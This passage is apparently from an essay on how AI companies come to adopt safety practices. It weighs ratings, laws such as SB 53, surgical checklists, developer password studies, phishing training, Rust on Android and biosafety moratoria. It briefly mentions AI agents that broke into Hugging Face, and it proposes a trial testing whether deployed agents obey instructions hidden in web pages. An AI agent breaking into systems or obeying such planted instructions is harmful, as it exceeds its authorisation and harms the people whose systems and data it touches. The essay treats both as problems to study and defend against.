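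The effort a company puts into its answers also affects its score. After the researchers sent out provisional scores in 2025, companies corrected or added to their disclosures, and the average score rose by almost ten points within weeks, too quickly to reflect changes in how they train models. The exchange did produce new public information, including on how companies protect their models from theft. Eight of the 13 companies now disclose this, but their descriptions don't show whether the protections work.

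### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the pause letter that Bengio signed in 2023, grades companies on safety. Its reviewers give grades from A to F based on evidence about areas such as dangerous-capability tests, safety frameworks and whistleblowing. In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, and five other companies got D+ or lower, including Meta, which got an F, according to *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post about the results.

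The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Anthropic got a C+, the same as six months earlier. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, level with Google DeepMind, and Meta rose from D to D+. Elon Musk's xAI fell from D to F, and China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral also failed.

Meta is the best candidate for a company that a ranking changed, since it rose from an F to fourth place in under two years. The institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework and with paying outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe, which is conduct and not just a written policy. But Meta also had European and Californian rules to prepare for, and the institute offers no evidence that anyone there acted because of the grade.

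Small changes in a company's score may not reflect any change in its practices. The seven reviewers, who include Stuart Russell and David Krueger, each decide how to weigh the evidence. The latest edition added two subjects, military use and the handling of serious incidents, so a company could lose marks for work it was already doing. A company can also gain credit by answering the institute's own survey, which is one of the 37 things the reviewers consider. The evidence stops at 3 June, before the Hugging Face break-in and before Anthropic and OpenAI let in embedded evaluators.

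A low grade doesn't seem to hurt a company much. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, even though the institute was publicly grading them on such commitments twice a year. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the report as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement for it.

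Unlike either index, Gender Shades identified one defect that anyone could understand and engineers knew how to fix, and fixing it made the product better. A grade of D for "existential safety" gives an engineer much less to work on, and improving the grade might mean delaying a release.

### What the new laws require

Four sets of rules now cover frontier developers. Some of their main requirements are:

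| Rule | Applies from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | August 2025, with penalties from August 2026 | Assess and reduce listed risks, and report serious incidents to regulators |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
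| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |

Signing the EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, so a company that doesn't sign must show regulators that it complies in some other way. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York and California rules. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first US state to require audits of large frontier developers.

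SB 53 makes several voluntary company practices mandatory. A large developer must publish a framework and can be fined for not following it. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model. It can't decide for itself which models count as frontier models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, because the law defines them by the amount of computing used in training.

The clearest responses to outside rules so far are published documents. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as European and American deadlines approached, though some still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

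In one case, Google added a danger to its framework, harmful manipulation, that the EU code also lists. Wan and colleagues note the match and take it as evidence of the code's influence. The inference is reasonable, although one of the index's leaders also helped write the code. Covering manipulation in the framework should lead Google to test for it, but the match doesn't show how much testing followed.

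Companies that signed the code scored about 11 points higher on the transparency index than those that didn't, probably because more open companies were more willing to sign. The code can't have caused the difference, because it appeared while the researchers were already scoring.

SB 53 requires some of the whistleblower protections that "A Right to Warn" called for in 2024. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally and send regular updates to anyone who uses it. They may not punish safety staff who take a serious concern to the authorities. OpenAI had published its policy on raising concerns before the law existed, so SB 53 did not prompt it. Having a policy is also not enough if the company undermines it. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, but said the company had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stopped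 a former employee from criticising Meta.

Incident reports are harder to judge. California keeps them confidential and will publish only an anonymous summary each year, starting in 2027. SB 53's definition of an incident is also narrow, since much of it applies only when somebody is hurt or killed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so it is debatable whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. The company disclosed it publicly within two days anyway, much sooner than the law would have required.

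Governments have had a faster effect by giving orders. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. The order did not depend on anyone at Anthropic agreeing with it, but it controlled who could use the model and set no requirements for testing the next one.

### Whether rules produce only paperwork

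Critics of rules expect companies to produce the required document and carry on as before. Bernstein and colleagues share this worry, noting that organisations usually respond to regulation by setting up compliance departments, which can end up existing only for show. Hospitals are a well-known example.

In 2009 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-point checklist for operating theatres. Before the first cut, for instance, the team confirms the patient's identity and the operation aloud. In the first study, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after hospitals adopted the checklist, and complications fell from 11% to 7%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World*. Hospitals around the world adopted it, and Ontario pressed all of its hospitals to do so.

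Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before and after 101 hospitals adopted a checklist, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. Complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance. The same checklist had apparently halved deaths in the first study, but it had almost no measurable effect when the whole province adopted it.

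Defenders of the checklist reply that many Ontario teams weren't really using it. The hospitals reported close to 100% compliance, which Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, thought unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. A nurse can tick 19 boxes in a few seconds without anybody speaking. Doctors writing in Longwoods also criticised the study's method, though some of them had led the checklist's introduction and had a stake in its success. Ontario's death rate was already less than half that in the first study, so there was less room to lower it.

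The reply is plausible, but it supports much of the critics' case. If a checklist works only when teams take it seriously, then requiring it is not enough, and what the team believes matters. The alternative is to check something that a team can't produce without doing the work. Raji and Buolamwini ran Microsoft's product on their own photographs rather than asking whether the company had a fairness policy. The Stanford panel could refuse a vague promise and withhold the money until it received a specific one.

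By that standard, SB 53 is a mixed design. Fining a developer for breaking its own framework gives it a reason to follow the framework, but also a reason to write one too vague to break. The Future of Life Institute's complaint about missing thresholds suggests this risk is real. The fines are also small. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation and applies its heaviest duties to companies with revenue above $500 million a year, so the maximum fine would cost the smallest of them about 0.2% of annual revenue. Bad publicity or a lost government contract would probably worry such a company more.

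How much the Illinois audits reveal will depend on what the auditors check. If they only confirm that a company has a framework and a signed record of each test, they will learn about as much as Ontario learned from its hospitals. They could find out whether a bad result ever delayed a release by picking several releases, reading the original test logs and rerunning some of the tests. That requires access to the models and skilled people, many of whom work for the companies being audited.

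## Does changing a belief change what people do? Evidence from software developers and security

Ontario's surgical checklist may have achieved so little because staff who saw no point in it only ticked the boxes. If so, anyone who wants safer AI has to change what practitioners believe, and the people who rely on arguments, courses and fellowships are right to start with beliefs.

The rival view is that what people do depends much more on working conditions, such as the tools they have, what a manager or customer has explicitly asked for, and the default when nobody makes a choice. For example, an engineer will still run a safety test she thinks is pointless if the release system does so automatically, and may skip one she thinks is vital if it takes two days she doesn't have.

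Hardly anyone has tested whether changing an AI team's beliefs changes what it does. Software security is the nearest field with good evidence, because researchers there can inspect the code developers write rather than ask them about it.

### What AI researchers agreed with, and what followed

AI researchers have endorsed safety practices for years. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 17% of those contacted (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Of the respondents, 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, and 59% agreed that institutions should seriously discuss the ethics of publishing work before releasing it. And 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons.

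In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues found even more agreement in 2023. They asked 92 experts from companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, and 51 experts replied. On average, respondents agreed with every statement. About 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit their models.

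Practice since then has been patchier. The year after Zhang and colleagues' survey, NeurIPS began to require impact statements, a mild form of ethical reflection, and many authors spent little time on them. The researchers who said they might resign over autonomous weapons have not faced that exact choice. The nearest case is the protest over Google's work on Project Maven, in which far more employees signed a letter than resigned.

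Frontier developers adopted the tests they could run themselves, and most now check new models for dangerous capabilities. They were slower to give outsiders access. External groups had tested some models earlier, but METR got access to Anthropic similar to an employee's only in October 2026, more than three years after nearly every expert in the survey had endorsed outside audits.

The surveys show that a practice can have almost unanimous support among experts and still take years to be adopted. This does not show that the respondents were insincere. Most of them had no power over a release or an audit, and neither survey tracked what they did afterward. Agreeing with a statement was also easy, because the experts did not have to say how long a delay they would accept or whose budget should pay for the audit.

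### What a change of intention is worth

Experiments can show how much behaviour changes when intentions do. Researchers randomly choose some people to receive a treatment that strengthens an intention, such as to exercise more, and then compare their behaviour with that of untreated people. Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) combined 47 such experiments. On average, the treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36.

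Both figures are in standard deviations, which measure how much people ordinarily differ from one another. If a company's engineers each run ten safety tests a month on average, with a standard deviation of five, an effect of 0.36 would mean 1.8 extra tests a month per engineer. The average treated person has a stronger intention than about 75% of the untreated group, but outranks only about 64% of it on behavior. With no effect, both percentages would be 50%.

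*Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reviews this research and three later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments.

| Experiments pooled | What the treatment changed | Size of that change | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 on various behaviours (2006) | Intentions | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 11 on physical activity (2012) | Intentions | 0.45 | 0.15 |
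| 25 on physical activity or healthy eating (2016) | Intentions | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 87 interventions (2016) | Attitudes | 0.47 | 0.38 |

Behaviour changed less than intentions or attitudes in every row, but it did change, so the strongest version of the rival view is wrong. Webb and Sheeran also found that treatments that changed intentions more tended to change behaviour more.

The table makes persuasion look more effective than it is, though, because it covers only experiments in which the treatment had changed people's minds. Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 studies in which intentions had barely changed, and behaviour still changed by 0.20. If the same thing happened in the 47 successful experiments, more than half of the change in behaviour may have come from something other than changed intentions, such as practice or greater confidence.

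Conner and Norman describe several conditions under which people are more likely to do what they intend, including having a stable intention. In one study the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable and 0.27 among those whose intentions wavered. Difficult goals and competing goals weaken the link. For Hanna, the invented engineer whose tests weren't ready for the June release, the competing goal was fixing a billing fault. A manager who reassigned the billing work might have helped her get the tests ready more than a second talk on hidden instructions would have.

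### Knowledge, habits and access

If intentions only partly explain behaviour, it matters what else an organiser could try to change. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) brings together meta-analyses from health, the environment and other fields, and sorts interventions by what they tried to change. In the table, "negligible" means an average effect below about 0.2 standard deviations, and "large" means at least 0.8.

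| Average effect on behaviour | What the intervention targeted |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Knowledge, beliefs, general attitudes, general skills, trust in institutions, legal and administrative sanctions |
| Small | Emotions, skills for the particular behaviour, attitudes to the particular behaviour, social norms, reminders, material incentives |
| Medium | Habits, social support |
| Large | Access |

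Access means making the behaviour easier, including through defaults. Bringing vaccination sites closer to people, or giving them transport, doubled the share who got vaccinated. Giving people information about vaccines or correcting misinformation had almost no effect.

Correlations can overstate how much knowledge changes behaviour. In one meta-analysis, people who knew more about finance also managed their money better, but the correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.09 when researchers measured the behaviour after the knowledge rather than before. People may learn about things they already do. Similarly, Field found that practitioners who know the safety literature worry more about AI, but they may have read it because they were already worried.

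In the ranking, interventions aimed at attitudes to a particular behaviour, such as "running this test before Friday is worth my time", did better than those aimed at general beliefs, such as "AI could be catastrophic". This suggests that the specific attitudes are more worth changing. Vael Gates's interviews dealt mostly with general beliefs, which may help explain why 51% of those who replied months later reported a lasting effect on their beliefs but only 15% reported a new action at work.

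The table gives little support for rules either, since legal and administrative sanctions are in the "negligible" row with knowledge. Albarracín and colleagues say that people sometimes resist when they feel a rule takes away their freedom. But they also acknowledge that vaccine mandates worked in many places, and the boundaries between their categories are unclear. They give a pollution tax as an example of a sanction, but count a tax on alcohol, which had a large effect, as a restriction on access. Counting the alcohol tax as a sanction would narrow the gap between the two categories.

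More importantly, most of this evidence concerns members of the public making personal choices. It is easier to ignore an instruction to exercise than an instruction from a manager, and a company with lawyers responds to a fine differently from a person deciding whether to get vaccinated. The review gives reason to doubt that information alone will change practitioners' conduct, but it is a poor guide to how well a law would work on their employers.

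### Reading a code of ethics

Professional bodies often respond to a scandal by revising their code of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society for computer scientists, did so in 2018. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading the code affects ethical decisions.

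In one study, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers imagined joining a company as lead developer and decided what to do in 11 situations, such as whether to take sensitive code home on a personal drive. About half of each group, chosen at random, were told that the company's culture was based on the ACM code of ethics. They read a short version of the code and could open the full one. The others were told only that the company had strong ethical standards.

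The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. Excluding two students who had apparently not read the full text didn't change this. Although 159 of the 168 participants said ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important to an organisation's success, 12 of the 63 students and 42 of the 105 professionals chose to write software that would cheat an official test when one situation called for it.

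That situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to emit less pollution whenever they detected an inspection. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues tentatively suggest that linking a decision to a real case might influence developers more than a list of principles, which would support the view that events change minds. But nobody randomly assigned students to know about Volkswagen, and those who follow such news may already have cared more about ethics. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the study can't show whether the pattern holds for working developers.

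The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment is a stricter test of the code than it may seem. In the experiment, the code's text added little to that reminder. The experiment also measured what people said they would do in imagined situations, where following the code had no downside for them.

### Asking for secure passwords

A better test is to examine the code developers write. When a website stores passwords as ordinary text, anyone who steals the database can read them. Developers prevent this by hashing each password, which means scrambling it with a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. Nearly every security specialist would agree that a site needs this basic precaution.

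In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) gave 40 computer science students in Bonn up to eight hours to build the registration page for a social network. They told half the students to store passwords securely. They told the other half that the study was about how easy certain programming tools were to use, and didn't mention security.

Twelve of the 20 students who received the request stored the passwords securely. None of the other 20 did, and only two of them tried.

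Ignorance explains only part of this. Eight of the students who received no request said afterwards that they hadn't known hashing was important. Another eight said that it wasn't part of the task, that getting the page to work mattered more, or that they had known it was necessary but hadn't done it. A lecture on hashing might have helped the first group, but the others mainly needed someone to make the request.

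The students also misjudged themselves. Of the 14 who were asked to store the passwords securely and thought they had, nine said they would have done so without being asked. That is hard to believe, given how the students who weren't asked behaved.

Some students said they would have taken more care for a real employer. So Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers to finish its registration page (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019). One freelancer guessed it was a study, leaving 42 for the main analysis.

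| Participants | Stored passwords securely when asked | Stored passwords securely when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Freelancers, first version submitted | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |

When freelancers submitted a page that stored passwords in plain text, the supposed start-up asked them to fix it. Twelve of the 18 who got this request then hashed the passwords, and half of the 18 took about three hours or less. One called it "a piece of cake" and finished in ten minutes, but used an outdated method. Thirty freelancers later claimed to store passwords securely even without instructions, but 14 of them had first submitted insecure code.

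The freelancer experiment probably slightly exaggerates the effect of asking for security. About 72% of the freelancers accepted the job when the offer didn't mention security, compared with 49% when it did. Some who felt unsure about security may have turned down the offer that mentioned it, leaving a more capable group.

*Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) reports a further study, of 36 company developers. They did better than the students overall, but an explicit request still made a significant difference. The result has now held for three groups with quite different experience, and most findings about developers are repeated less often than that.

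These studies provide clearer evidence for explicit requirements than for better tools. Half the students used Spring, a programming framework with secure password storage built in, and the rest had to write their own. When asked for security, seven of ten Spring users succeeded, compared with five of ten of the others, but the groups were too small for that difference to mean much. When nobody asked, the built-in feature helped none of the ten Spring users, who had to switch it on themselves. AI companies could run into the same problem if they build a good set of safety tests but leave each team to find it.

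Tools that interrupt people seem to work better. Naiakshina and colleagues cite an experiment by Gorski and others in which a programming tool warned developers about insecure code as they wrote it and offered advice. Of those who saw the warning, 73% improved their code.

Even among the 21 freelancers explicitly told to store passwords securely, eight failed to do so at first. Some used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse in a second. Another freelancer, who used Base64 only after the follow-up request, accepted the requirement without understanding it, explaining that the password was no longer visible. A manager who tells an AI team to "test for deception" may get a similarly inadequate test unless the request specifies which test to run and what counts as passing.

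### Training hospital staff to spot phishing

Many companies rely on training to stop phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening harmful links or giving away passwords. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, through eight monthly rounds of fake phishing emails.

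The hospital randomly divided employees into five groups. When people in four of the groups clicked on a fake link, they saw one of four kinds of training page. People in the fifth group saw only an error message. Across all the emails, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's.

The choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of employees clicked on a link to reset an Outlook password, and 31% clicked on one about a change in holiday policy. By the eighth month, 56% of staff had fallen for at least one email. Employees also had to take a general security course every year, and those who had just finished it clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before.

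Very little teaching took place in the trial, so it doesn't rule out that teaching people well improves their behavior. Employees saw the training page only after clicking, so in a typical round about nine in ten never saw it. More than half of the visits to the page ended within ten seconds, and staff completed the training in fewer than a quarter of visits. People who finished the interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish training may be more careful anyway.

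Ho and colleagues also review earlier trials. In the largest, which covered 14,000 employees of another organisation over 15 months, people who got training clicked more often than those who didn't. A later study by the same team found that training worked no better than an email warning of consequences for clicking again, which suggests that any benefit from training came mostly from the reminder.

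Google addressed the same problem by requiring its staff, from early 2017, to log in with a small physical key, which won't work on a fake website even if the employee has been fooled. In 2018 Google said that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost control of a work account to phishing since the requirement began. That is the company's own claim and there was no comparison group, but the key protects even people who click on the holiday email.

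### Microsoft, Project Zero and Android

Other parts of the software industry have changed the conditions of work on a much larger scale. In January 2002, after computer worms had spread through Microsoft's products, Bill Gates told all staff to fix security problems rather than add features when they had to choose. Microsoft then stopped most work on Windows for about two months while some 8,500 people took security training and searched the code for flaws.

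In August 2003 the Blaster worm exploited a flaw that the search had missed. In 2004 Microsoft made a set of practices, the Security Development Lifecycle, compulsory for most of its products. Teams had to work out how an attacker might misuse a design, stop using certain risky programming functions, run automatic checks on their code and pass a final security review before release.

Windows Vista was the first version of Windows to go through the whole process. By Microsoft's count, researchers disclosed 66 flaws in Vista in its first year, compared with 119 in Windows XP's first year. The comparison is rough, because the number of known flaws depends on how hard people look, and Microsoft was judging its own programme. Training was part of the process throughout, so the figures don't distinguish the effect of what the engineers learned from the effect of what the company required.

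Deadlines changed how software companies behaved without anyone training their staff. Before 2014, a company that learned of a flaw in its software could often take as long as it liked to fix it. In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies'. It gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details whether or not a fix is ready. In January 2015 the team published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to fix it, and Microsoft complained. Project Zero kept the 90-day deadline but added a two-week grace period for companies with a fix on the way.

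According to Project Zero, companies took about 80 days on average to fix the flaws it reported in 2018, and 52 days in 2021. Faster ways of sending out updates probably helped. But the disclosure deadline also gave managers a reason to fix flaws they thought unimportant, because any attacker could learn about a flaw once the deadline passed.

Android provides the clearest numbers. Programs written in the languages C and C++ can accidentally read or write memory they shouldn't touch, and attackers exploit these mistakes to take control of computers. Programmers have known about the danger for decades, but even careful ones still make the mistakes. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of them because the compiler, the software that turns code into a working program, rejects code that might misuse memory.

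Around 2019 Google began writing new Android code in memory-safe languages, leaving most of the old code in place. Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. In November 2025 Google reported that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall only because other kinds of flaw became more common.

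Google had no control version of Android for comparison, and it introduced other protections over the same years. But the explanation is unusually convincing because the mechanism is direct. An engineer writing ordinary Rust doesn't need to remember the danger, agree that it is serious or find time to check for it.

### Persuading the people who choose the default

Belief may still matter a great deal, but mostly among the few people who choose the tools and write the requirements. Somebody had to decide that Microsoft would stop work on Windows, that Project Zero would publish after 90 days and that Android's new code would use a different language. These decisions were expensive and contested, and the people who made them had come to think that security was worth the cost.

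The reply fits the password studies well. The most effective intervention in those studies was a sentence in the job description, and only a client who cared about security, or had a reason to, would think to write it.

It also changes who a persuader should talk to. Convincing 100 engineers that a test is important may produce fewer tests than convincing the one person who decides what the release system checks. Arkose held calls with mid-career professionals, some of whom have or will have that kind of job. But it measured how much they expected to speed up their own involvement in AI safety. It would have been useful to know how many could set requirements for others.

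However, the people who set defaults don't always act out of conviction. They can also change a default because of lost sales, regulators or convenience. Microsoft's customers were angry about the worms, and a chief executive who privately thought the danger was exaggerated might have given the same order to keep those customers. Google found that changes written in Rust took less time to review and were rolled back less often, which gave managers a reason to approve Rust even if they cared little about security.

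Ordinary engineers' beliefs still matter once a default is in place. Someone has to read the warnings, and people who resent a compulsory check can usually find a way around it. Volkswagen, for example, wrote software that recognised a mandatory emissions test so that its cars would pass.

### How far AI work resembles software security

AI engineers work under conditions much like those of the developers in these studies. They have deadlines, the harm from a mistake usually falls on somebody else, and missing safety work is invisible until something goes wrong. Their companies also train and release models through shared computer systems, so they can build in safeguards that every team gets automatically. OpenAI's compulsory monitoring of its stronger models is one such safeguard. Its software that looks for programs scoring a model's written reasoning works similarly to a tool that warns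 about insecure code.

But the security examples had known solutions. Specialists already knew how to store a password, and Rust's designers could define exactly which uses of memory to forbid. Nobody can yet write a rule that rejects every deceptive model. People need to invent better tests before AI companies can make them compulsory, and they probably won't do that well unless they believe the problem is real. Tests for AI may also go out of date quickly. Several freelancers used MD5, a once-common hashing method that attackers had long since learned to defeat, and a default that nobody reviews can also keep an outdated method in use.

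Android's programmers make thousands of small, similar choices, which suit a default. But a frontier developer releases a major model a few times a year, and senior people argue over each release. A release rule can shape that argument, but the same people may have the power to waive it.

Defaults can also produce safety work in name only, as when software filled in most of the environmental sections of Hugging Face's model cards. The security evidence therefore applies best to routine precautions such as isolating risky experiments, monitoring agents and running an agreed set of tests. It applies less well to choosing what to research or deciding whether a company should release a particular model.

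### A trial for AI teams

A company with many product teams could test the two views against each other. Suppose 120 teams at several firms build AI agents for customers, and all of them should be checking whether their agents obey instructions hidden in web pages. A lottery would divide the teams into four groups of 30:

| | No change to the release system | Release system runs the tests automatically |
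|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | Teams carry on as before | Default only |
| Persuasion | An hour's discussion with an expert and a live demonstration of an attack | Both |

In the two groups on the right, a team could still release an agent that failed a test, but a named person would have to record the reason. The lottery should assign whole teams, because colleagues talk and share code.

Researchers would survey the engineers' beliefs before the trial, a month later and after a year, and use company records to track what they did. A better measure than the number of tests run is whether the team fixed the faults before release. Test counts would automatically favor the default, since the automatic system would run every test. Outside testers who didn't know which group a team belonged to should also attack the released agents with tricks that the automatic tests don't cover, to reveal teams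 that had only learned to pass the tests.

If belief drives conduct, the persuaded teams should fix more faults even without the automatic tests. If conditions matter more, running the tests by default should improve the work of engineers whose opinions haven't changed. The group with both would show whether conviction makes people take the test results more seriously, for instance by overriding fewer of them. With 60 teams in each group being compared, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 55% in the share of teams that fixed a serious fault, but it could easily miss a smaller effect.

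After a year, the companies could switch off the automatic tests for half the teams that had them. Whether a team kept testing would show if it had acquired a habit or a belief, or had been relying on the system.

A second lottery could test the reply about the people who choose defaults. Researchers would offer the same discussion and demonstration to the heads of engineering at 100 firms chosen randomly from 200, give all 200 the automatic tests for free, and record which firms had made the tests compulsory six months later. Frontier developers are too few for a lottery among their chief executives, but many smaller firms build products on those developers' models, and each has someone who decides what must happen before a release.

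## Does change last after a scare? Evidence from biosafety

A head of engineering who makes a safety test compulsory after an accident could drop it two years later, when the accident no longer gets attention and a release is running late. People who expect scares to reform a field think this is unlikely, because those who lived through one will remember it and teach their juniors to be careful. Others expect attention to fade unless someone builds the reform into arrangements that continue after the fear has passed, such as grant conditions, staff training and regular inspections.

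It is too early to tell from AI whether changes last after a scare, because the field's most serious scare so far, the Hugging Face break-in, happened only in July 2026. Biologists have had several scares over their own work since the 1970s, most of them long enough ago to see which changes lasted. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, was involved in much of this history.

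| Scare | What stopped | Who stopped it | For how long | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Certain gene-splicing experiments | The scientists | About seven months | NIH guidelines, still in force |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2012 | Work on making the virus spread more easily | The flu researchers | One year | US reviews of research that others could misuse |
| US laboratory accidents, 2014 | New federal money for some experiments on three kinds of virus | The US government | Three years | About half of the recommended reforms, and a review system that the government has since replaced twice |
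| Mirror life, December 2024 | Work aimed at creating mirror organisms | Researchers, then funders | Two years so far | Too early to say |

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from two different sources. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published an open letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone some experiments with it until they had assessed the dangers. Berg's group worried, for example, that a bacterium carrying cancer-causing or drug-resistance genes might escape from a laboratory. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science.

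Nobody had fallen ill. The scare was a prediction by people who did this research themselves and whose own work the moratorium would delay.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with some lawyers, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. Luis Campos, a historian of science, calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human" in Ornes (2026), *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and the scientists did not start on guidelines until the lawyers brought up liability. Fear of being sued may have been one reason the scientists governed themselves, although admirers of the meeting often hold it up as a model and credit their conscience.

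The participants agreed to resume most experiments with precautions that matched the risk, and NIH turned this into official guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines have lasted largely because NIH tied them to funding. They are a condition of its grants, and they require an institution that works with recombinant DNA to register a biosafety committee and report significant accidents within 30 days, or immediately in the more dangerous cases (NIH, 2026). Researchers have to get their experiments past the committee whether or not they have heard of Berg.

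The committees stayed in place, but NIH loosened the restrictions considerably within a few years, as the feared dangers failed to appear. That was a reasonable outcome, since NIH changed the rules to fit the evidence. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the nearly 50-year-old guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards, set lighter requirements for low-risk research, and keep the committees.

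### The flu researchers' pause

H5N1 bird flu has killed roughly half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared that the viruses would escape or that somebody would copy the method.

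In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced that they would stop research on modified H5N1 viruses for 60 days. According to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, the two team leaders had promoted the idea with the chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board. The pause lasted a year. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that 40 of the scientists then endorsed a letter supporting a return to work in countries that had dealt with the safety questions.

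The researchers kept their promise, but it was only to pause their work while others discussed it, and both teams published their results during the pause. The lasting change came from the US government, which told its funding agencies in March 2012 to review research that others could misuse, and in 2014 gave universities part of the responsibility for those reviews.

### The accidents of 2014

*Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Haines and Gronvall, 2023) describes three failures at US government laboratories that came to light within a few months in 2014, none of which made anyone ill. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had contaminated a mild flu sample with a dangerous strain and sent it to another laboratory. CDC staff had also used an untested method to kill anthrax bacteria, exposing 75 colleagues. At the National Institutes of Health, somebody clearing out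 a cold room found a cardboard box from 1954 with six vials of smallpox, two of which still held live virus.

The White House told federal and federally funded laboratories to stop work, review their procedures and search for other forgotten samples. In October 2014 it also halted new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. NIH resumed this funding in December 2017, but a government panel had to review the riskiest proposals before NIH could fund them.

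Two expert committees recommended 33 actions. Haines and Gronvall checked each one against regulations, official websites and news reports up to 2022, and found that the government had completed 16, partly completed 11 and not carried out six. They write that efforts "were lost or forgotten over time".

Many of the completed actions were changes to regulations or inspections. For example, laboratories must now document their safety drills and tell staff how to reach an anonymous hotline. Two of the most important uncompleted actions needed money or a new organisation. One was a research programme to find out which safety methods work, which an earlier estimate suggested could start with $10 million. The other was a system for reporting mistakes without punishment, like the one pilots use. But cost can't be the whole explanation, because ethics training for people who handle the most dangerous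 pathogens was never introduced either, though it needed little more than a new sentence in the regulations.

This is some of the best evidence on whether reforms fade, because Haines and Gronvall worked from a fixed list rather than asking officials to rate their own work. It covers what the government did, not how carefully people handle pathogens. Laboratories reported 193 releases of regulated pathogens and toxins in 2018, but that figure is a poor measure of safety because more careful laboratories may report more of their spills.

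### From the funding pause to the 2026 ban

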